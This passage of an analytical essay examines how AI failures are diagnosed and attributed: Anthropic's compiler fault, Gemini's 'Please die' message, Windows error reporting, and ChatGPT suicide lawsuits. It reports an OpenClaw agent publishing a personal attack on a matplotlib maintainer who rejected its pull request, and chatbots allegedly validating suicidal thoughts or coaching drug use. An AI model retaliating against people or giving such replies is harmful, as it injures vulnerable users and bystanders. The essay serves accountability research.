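In August the engineers thought they had found the underlying cause. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers, so two steps could identify different words as the most probable. The engineers rewrote the code to fix this and removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a second fault, in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. Without the workaround, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only with certain models handling certain numbers of requests at once.

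The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools. They eventually wrote a short piece of code that reproduced the fault and sent it to the engineers responsible for the compiler. They could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution.

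Users' reports were more helpful once Anthropic knew what to look for. After finding the fault in Haiku 3.5, it noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same explanation, and undid the change there too.

To a user, the compiler bug would have looked just like the random mistakes that every language model makes, and anyone who dismissed the bad replies as chance would have missed it. A developer that sees an occasional strange reply from a good model can't assume that the model's weights caused it.

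### Gemini's message to a student

Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about the difficulties of ageing adults when it called him a burden on society and ended with "Please die. Please." His sister Sumedha was sitting next to him, and CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* quotes both describing how frightened they were. *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* (2024) dates the conversation to 13 November 2024. TechRadar's *Did Google's Gemini AI spontaneously threaten a user?* reports that Sumedha posted the message on Reddit with the conversation log, and it spread quickly.

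The failure was unmistakable, and the person who received it recognised it at once. The full log was public, but diagnosis of the cause made almost no progress.

Google first said that the message broke its rules and appeared to be isolated to this conversation, according to Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*. It said it was disabling further sharing or continuation of the conversation while it investigated. It told CBS News that language models sometimes produce nonsensical responses and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. Benzinga reported that Google's investigation later concluded the problem was not systemic, but that Google could not rule out that somebody had maliciously provoked the reply. Reddy says he did nothing to provoke it. CBS News asked Google whether users can manipulate Gemini into such a response, but Google did not answer that question.

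Google's statements don't explain what caused the message. Calling it nonsensical only classifies it, and poorly, since it was grammatical, coherent and addressed to the reader. Google may have found out more than it published, but its statements are consistent with a random slip, something about that particular conversation, a fault in a safety filter, or interference by a user. Google also didn't say what action it had taken, so outsiders couldn't judge whether that action fixed the problem or just blocked similar wording.

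For a short time, other users could continue the shared conversation, and PPC Land collected posts from some who received more messages of the same kind. One reported that this happened "pretty often" if the user's message ended with a blank space, and that waiting a little or switching to another account made it stop. These are claims from social media, but an odd detail like the blank space can help engineers find a fault.

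The experiments are weaker evidence about the original message than they seem, because the users were continuing a conversation in which Gemini had already told someone to die. A language model tends to continue in the tone of the preceding text, so a second hostile reply is much less surprising than the first. To investigate the first, someone would need to rerun the conversation up to Reddy's last question many times, with the same model version and settings. If the threat came back in one run out of ten, something in the conversation was triggering it. If 100,000 runs produced nothing like it, a very rare slip or a temporary fault in Google's servers would be more likely. Google could run this test, but outsiders could not, particularly after Google disabled the shared conversation, which it had good reason to do.

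Another strange Gemini failure, in 2025, had a somewhat better outcome. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* describes users' reports between June and early August that Gemini repeatedly insulted itself while working on tasks. In one case it wrote "I am a disgrace" more than 80 times in a row. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug" (Engadget, *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself*, 2025). Google told Ars Technica that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini's traffic and that the company had already released a partial fix (*Google Gemini struggles to write code*).

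Google gave this failure a name and a rough upper limit on its frequency, which it never did for the threat. "Looping" describes what the model did but doesn't explain why it repeated self-loathing rather than something else. But Google had many examples to work from, so it could check whether a fix reduced their number. It couldn't do that with the threat, because after a single case, a week without another would be no evidence that a fix had worked.

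In March 2026 a father sued Google over his son's suicide, alleging that Gemini had drawn his son into a series of delusions (O'Brien, 2026). Gadget Review's *Father Sues Google, Claiming Gemini Replaced Reality for Son* presents the message to Reddy as an early warning. It may have been one, or the two cases may have only the product's name in common. Nobody outside Google can tell without knowing what caused the message to Reddy.

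### Crash reports from a billion computers

Microsoft faced failures on this scale long before chatbots existed. By the late 1990s its software ran on tens of millions of computers, and programmers could no longer read the crash reports one at a time. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes the system Microsoft built in response, Windows Error Reporting, which ran on about a billion computers by 2009.

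When a program crashes or stops responding for five seconds, Windows detects it and prepares a report. The user only has to give permission. The report starts with a short label containing the program, its version and the exact place in the code where it stopped. Microsoft's servers sort reports with the same label into groups called buckets, then use around 500 further rules to split or merge them. The goal is one bucket per bug. For more than 90% of reports, the label is enough, and the server just adds one to a count. If programmers need more, they can ask for a copy of the computer's memory the next time anyone has the same crash.

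Windows prepares error reports automatically, so a user doesn't have to recognise the fault, decide that the software is to blame or save any evidence. Those are most of the steps at which a chatbot failure goes unreported. Glerum and colleagues estimate that users of Windows Vista submitted 70% to 80% of the reports their computers prepared.

With so many reports, Microsoft could find causes that it could not have found from any single report. In one case, crashes were occurring in a part of Windows that seemed to have no bugs. Programmers found that 96% of the affected computers had a particular driver (a small program that operates a device) made by another company, a far higher share than among all computers. That company checked its driver and found a bug. OpenAI used the same reasoning to trace the goblins to the Nerdy personality. The method works even if the faulty component leaves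 no trace where the crash occurs, as long as the reports record which components were present.

Scale also helped with rare bugs. Soon after the system started, it isolated bugs in Windows NT and Office that had existed for more than five years but occurred too rarely for anyone to find them in a laboratory. Some were *Heisenbugs*, which, much like Anthropic's compiler fault, change or vanish when a programmer tries to study them. In a trial with 3.6 million users of another Microsoft program, fewer than 0.18% had two or more failures in a month, but with so many users that still produced thousands of repeated examples.

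Microsoft also found that a bug in an automatic report was 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to be fixed as one that a person had reported. Glerum and colleagues say this is because automatic reports record the program's internal state, while people describe symptoms. Some of the difference may instead come from the kinds of bug each method finds, since people also report problems other than crashes, which may be harder to fix. But Glerum and colleagues' explanation fits Anthropic's experience well, because its users could describe a worse answer but couldn't identify the server it came from.

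The comparison favours Windows because the operating system can detect a crash. If a spreadsheet adds up a column wrongly, Windows sends no report. Software can't detect most of the chatbot failures that people worry about either, because flattery, goblins, insecure code and wrong doses of medicine all arrive in normal, finished replies. A chatbot developer can build the equivalent of crash reporting for replies that stop halfway, repeat a phrase 80 times or switch alphabets without warning. Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters after its 2025 faults. Detecting the other failures requires classifiers, which produce false positives.

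Chatbot failures are also harder to group by cause than software crashes. Two crashes at the same line of code very often have the same cause, but two flattering replies may have no words in common, and two replies with the same wording may have different causes. Even with crashes, Microsoft may have put as many as 37% of the reports for one test version of PowerPoint in the wrong group, usually because it had split reports of one bug across several groups.

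Glerum and colleagues assume that any bucket with only one report is a sorting error, because in ten years of experience real bugs had always been reported more than once. A chatbot developer can't assume that, because a real failure may be reported only once, as Gemini's message to Reddy was.

### What makes a cause findable

In the cases that ended with a convincing explanation, investigators had several examples of the failure and a record of something the examples shared. The more possible causes they have to rule out, the more examples they need. Suppose 100,000 drivers and other components each run on a tenth of all computers, independently of one another. If five computers crash, any given unrelated component has a one in 100,000 chance of being on all five, so on average one will match by coincidence. With ten crashes, the chance of any such coincidence falls to about one in 100,000,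 and a component on all ten is almost certainly involved. Investigators need more than ten examples in practice, because real components are often installed together and real causes are messier, but dozens or hundreds are often enough.

A larger service accumulates examples of a rare failure faster. At ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day, a one-in-a-billion failure happens about once every ten hours, so ten examples accumulate in four days. A service with ten million messages a day would need almost three years. The difference matters less for a one-in-a-million failure, because the larger service has ten examples within six minutes and the smaller one within a day, and either is fast enough. In both cases, somebody has to find the examples in the traffic. A developer that relies on reading a random 200,000 messages a day will need about 50 days to collect ten examples of the one-in-a-million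 failure.

More examples of a failure don't help if nobody has recorded what they have in common. OpenAI knew which personality had produced each reply, and Microsoft knew which drivers each computer was running. Both companies had started keeping these records before anyone suspected the information mattered. CrowdStrike had no such record for DeepSeek-R1's insecure code and had to find the words that triggered it by experiment. A developer could log the model version, server, settings and tools used for every reply with little loss of privacy. It would be harder to log that a user is lonely or has stopped sleeping, and the most serious failures may cluster among such users.

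A developer that can trigger a failure at will can make up for a shortage of examples by producing thousands more, then change one thing at a time to see what makes the failure stop. OpenAI could do this with the goblins because the Nerdy prompt reliably produced them. Anthropic could reproduce the compiler fault only after long work, and never on Sonnet 4. Google hasn't said that it could reproduce the threat to Reddy. Reproducing a failure is also the best test of a proposed cause, and OpenAI's account of the flattery would be more convincing if the company had tried to do so.

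Finally, investigators need access to whatever contains the fault. The goblins and the flattery came from the training process, and only OpenAI had the reward signals and examples used in it. CrowdStrike had DeepSeek-R1's weights but not its training records, so it could only suggest a cause. Anthropic's engineers needed the server software and the compiler to find their faults, and the training data would not have helped. A developer doesn't know in advance which of these it will need, and users don't have access to any of them, even when there are hundreds of millions of users.

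Several of these investigations also needed fewer users than the products eventually had. Before Vista's general release, Microsoft's programmers fixed 5,000 bugs that Windows Error Reporting had isolated in test versions, after other tools had helped them find and fix more than 100,000. They began testing Office 2010 with 9,000 of the company's own staff. Glerum and colleagues report that the programmers had fixed the bugs behind more than 22% of the error reports before any customer received the software.

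## Case reports: establishing which system, and who, was responsible

It was clear whose system was at fault when GPT-4o began flattering people and when Claude's answers got worse, but in other cases this is hard to establish. Holding the right party responsible for a harmful output requires knowing which system produced it, whether the model, the operator (the person or company that set the model up) or the user brought it about, and whether it caused the harm. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not help with the others.

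### Why a visible failure can be hard to trace

A screenshot of a bad reply may show an app's name but not the model behind it. Many apps run on the same model with different instructions, and one app may switch between several models.

The developer may also have changed the model since the incident. After Sam Nelson, 19, died of an overdose in May 2025, his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him to take a dangerous combination of drugs. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026), a company spokesperson said the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. Outsiders therefore can't test how that version responds to the same questions.

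Even with the right version, an investigator may not get the same reply. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose once in 50 attempts on average, an investigator who asks 50 times still has a 36% chance of never seeing it.

The reply also depends on text that a screenshot leaves out, such as earlier messages and any details the chatbot has saved from past conversations. An investigator who types the same question into a new account gives the model a different input and may get a very different reply. The *First Amended Complaint* in Raine v. OpenAI, citing OpenAI's safety report, says that GPT-4o scored 100% on single-prompt tests about self-harm instructions but 73.5% on tests with several turns. The longer tests may have been harder in other ways, but the complaint also quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

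People can stage a screenshot without changing the text it shows, by asking the chatbot to play a villain and then cropping out the request. Researchers who collect public posts can rate doubtful ones as less credible, but they can't recover what the user removed.

Agents have more parts that could be at fault than chatbots do. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) discusses OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents on one's own computer. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to organise some project materials and send an update, and the agent sends confidential information to the wrong group. The fault might lie in the user's vague request, the agent's plan, the plugin that retrieved the documents, or the settings that allowed the agent to send messages.

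### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a pull request with a small performance improvement to Matplotlib, the Python charting library. Willison (2026) noted that the code was clearly AI-generated and that the account's profile had the crustacean emoji typical of OpenClaw agents. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions and he had written up this task for beginners to learn from. The agent, using the name MJ Rathbun, then published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him by name of prejudice and gatekeeping.

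At first nobody outside knew who ran the agent, which model it used or what instructions it had. With ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had a record, but OpenClaw stores its data on the user's machine. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) explains that there is no central server between the user and the agent. News coverage was no substitute for those records. Ars Technica withdrew an article about the incident because it contained quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up.

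The best early evidence came from the agent's public activity on GitHub, the website where programmers share code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes compiling this record with a reader's help. The account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours without a break, and had published the attack eight hours into that period. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously.

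The public record is good evidence that software was doing the work, but much weaker evidence that nobody had told the software to attack him, because a single message from the operator during those eight hours would have left the same record. A reader commenting on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog post *Malicious AI* (2026) similarly objected that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt.

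The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. The operator claimed they gave the agent very little guidance, mostly in messages of five to ten words such as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. They also said they had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh doesn't say which of those models wrote the post.

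The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, the plain-English file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down, and not to be "an asshole". Shambaugh found none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training in the file and was struck mainly by how ordinary it was.

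These disclosures are useful but hard to verify. The operator's statement appeared on the agent's blog, which shows that its author could post there in mid-February but doesn't establish what the instructions said on the day of the attack. The agent published its own copy of SOUL.md, which matches the operator's but lacks the last several lines, and someone who controlled the blog could have written both. Even an honest operator might not know what the file said that day, because OpenClaw's default version includes an invitation for the agent to edit it. The operator could not say when the line about not standing down was added or changed. A dated history of the file would help settle this, and Shambaugh had asked for one before the operator came forward.

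Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%. He gives 20% to the operator having ordered or approved the attack, and 5% to a person having written it while posing as an AI. These are the estimates of one well-informed person who is also the victim. One of his reasons for the 5% is that nothing like this had happened before. That reason is weak, because with enough agents at work, even a reaction that follows one rejection in 100,000 will eventually occur. But more agents also mean more operators who might order an attack as a prank, so greater use makes both explanations more likely and doesn't help decide between them.

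A developer that wants to prevent another attack needs to know which scenario occurred. Shambaugh argues that the exact scenario doesn't matter, since personalised harassment is now easy to produce and hard to trace either way, and that may be true for the next victim. But if the operator ordered the post, the model failed to refuse a harmful request, and the developer can test it with similar requests. If the personality file was enough, the developer should test how agents with such files react to rejection. If the agent had gradually rewritten its own file, a test that starts with the original file would miss the problem. *No One to Blame* (2026) concludes that neither the operator nor observers could determine why the agent wrote the attack.

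Researchers could learn more by giving the published file to several models, rejecting each one's code a thousand times and counting the attacks. The operator's account would become more believable if one model retaliated in 5% of the runs, and less believable if none did. Even if none did, an edited file or something the agent had read earlier could still explain the original attack. This experiment wouldn't need more members of the public to run agents.

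### Raine v. OpenAI

In this case both sides rely on the same ChatGPT transcripts, and they disagree about what caused a death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, at first for schoolwork. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August in San Francisco Superior Court. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

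The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image for signs of self-harm in real time and flagged 377 messages, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. It alleges that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, yet OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. It also alleges that the user's last photograph, which showed his preparations, scored 0%. If so, the system missed the most urgent item when it scored that item alone, even though it had flagged hundreds of earlier messages.

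The complaint says OpenAI's systems tracked the crisis in real time, but it attributes the 0% score to the company's Moderation API, which outside developers can also use. The scores would show that OpenAI's systems had produced a warning if OpenAI stored them before the death, but only that its classifier could have produced one if somebody calculated them afterwards from the transcript. OpenAI's server records should show when the scores were computed.

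The complaint says that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, but a reply that recommends a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides' figures could be correct. The replies themselves are more informative than the counts, and the complaint quotes some very damaging ones, including what it describes as an offer to draft a suicide note.

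OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chat history shows it "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Insurance Journal, 2025). It said Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI also argued that he broke its rules by using ChatGPT without parental permission and by getting around its safeguards, Gizmodo reports. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* (1001rss) reports that the company also blamed, at least in part, his failure to heed warnings and other people's failure to respond to his distress. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was trying to find fault in everyone else.

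OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint used selective portions of the chats and that OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal. The company later added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

A complete transcript can settle the dispute about selection by showing whether ChatGPT made the offer, what came before it, and how often the chatbot recommended help. But a transcript alone can't establish whether ChatGPT caused the death, which OpenAI denies, because that depends on what would have happened if the boy had received different replies. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger anyway. They don't rule out that ChatGPT increased the danger, and bad replies may most affect people who are already at risk.

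A causal argument in the complaint has a similar weakness. The complaint alleges that OpenAI loosened its rules on self-harm on 12 February 2025, and that Adam's use then "skyrocketed", from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The new rules may have caused the increase, but he may also have written more because his condition was getting worse for other reasons. One person's record can't separate these explanations. The date of a written rule also doesn't show when the model he was using began to behave differently.

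Another lawsuit, filed in October 2026, concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who had no history of mental health problems, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). A police investigation reportedly found no family or emotional cause for his death. If this is right, OpenAI can't point to earlier illness as it does in Raine, but the lack of a known cause doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused his death.

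Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after conversations with ChatGPT that allegedly fed his delusions. His estate and hers sued separately. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's case continue alongside hers, partly because whether the chatbot caused her death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused his. Courts may therefore have to decide separately whether the same conversations caused each death.

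California's courts are now handling Raine together with other cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists it among the eight in the original request, and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) dates the order coordinating twelve cases to February 2026. The order does not address whether any of the claims are right, and the courts have yet to settle basic questions such as whether a chatbot is a product or a service. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

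The suit over Sam Nelson's death cites a California law that bars AI companies from defending themselves by claiming that a chatbot caused harm autonomously, CNA reports. Plaintiffs must still prove that the chatbot harmed someone. A similar rule for operators would be of little use in the matplotlib case until someone could identify the operator.

### Records that would answer each question

| Question | Most useful records | Would more users help? |
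|---|---|---|
| Which system produced the output? | A signed transcript with the model version, settings and server | Hardly, because one verified record is enough |
| Did the model, the operator or the user bring it about? | The whole conversation and dated copies of the instructions and memory, so that investigators can rerun it | Somewhat, but reruns help more |
| Did it cause the harm? | Outcomes for comparable groups of people who used different versions | Yes, especially if the effect is small or the harm is rare |

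A developer signs a transcript by using a secret key to compute a code from the text. Anyone can check the code with a matching public key, and the check fails if even one word has changed. The user can keep the signed copy, so the developer doesn't have to store the conversation.

The signature should cover everything the model received, including the system prompt and saved memories. Otherwise a user could still leave out the request to play a villain. If the model provider had signed the full input behind the attack on Shambaugh, the record would identify the model and contain any instruction the operator had sent it. But the operator would still have to release the record, and someone who runs a model at home has no provider to sign one.

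The version number alone is also not enough to identify the cause. Anthropic's infrastructure faults depended on the server, and the goblins came mostly from one personality setting.

Investigators who have the full input and the right model version can rerun the exchange, changing one thing at a time. Suppose a harmful reply appears in 30% of runs with an app's system prompt and in 1% without it. The operator's instructions then made the reply much more likely, but the result also depended on how the model responds to those instructions. Reruns can measure each party's contribution, but people still have to decide how much blame each deserves.

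### What large groups can show

Advocates of wide release can rightly reply that even if nobody can establish what caused a particular death, a developer with enough users can compare versions of its chatbot and find out whether one causes more deaths than another.

Suppose 10 in every 100,000 users die by suicide in a year, and a new version raises this to 11. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase by the usual statistical standards, a developer would have to follow about 16 million users of each version for a year, which only a very large service could do. If the new version doubled the rate, about 235,000 users of each would be enough.

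The developer would have to assign the versions at random, as it does in an A/B test. If users choose their version, the loneliest users may prefer the friendlier one, and a difference that already existed will look like an effect of the chatbot. If everyone gets the new version at once, the developer can only compare outcomes before and after the release, and other things will have changed over that time too. The developer also can't ethically keep giving people a version it suspects is killing them, so it would have to stop the test early or rely on records from tests it ran for other reasons.

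A developer doesn't normally know which of its users have died, either. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations by searching his devices after his death, according to the *First Amended Complaint*. The developer would see only that an account had become inactive. To count deaths, it would have to link accounts to death records, which would seriously intrude on privacy and require identifying users rather than removing identifiers before research.

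The developer could instead measure something more common, such as replies that encourage emotional reliance. Detecting an increase as large as the one OpenAI saw with GPT-5.4 takes about 92,000 independent replies from each of the two models, so a service far smaller than ChatGPT could do it. But this measures what the chatbot writes, so the developer would still need evidence that such replies harm people.

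A comparison between versions also misses any harm that both versions cause. To detect that harm, researchers would need to compare users with people who don't use the chatbot, and the two groups probably differ in many other ways.

Even a perfect comparison wouldn't settle an individual case. If the rate rises from 10 to 11 per 100,000, about one in eleven deaths among users of the new version is an extra one, but the figures don't show which, as with DeepSeek-R1's insecure code. A civil court generally asks whether a claim is more likely true than not. On the statistics alone, a claim about any one death would meet that standard only if the version at least doubled the risk. Evidence about the person, including the transcript, can make the claim more or less likely.

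Finding no difference in the number of suicides would not clear the developer either, because a version could cause some suicides while preventing an equal number of others.
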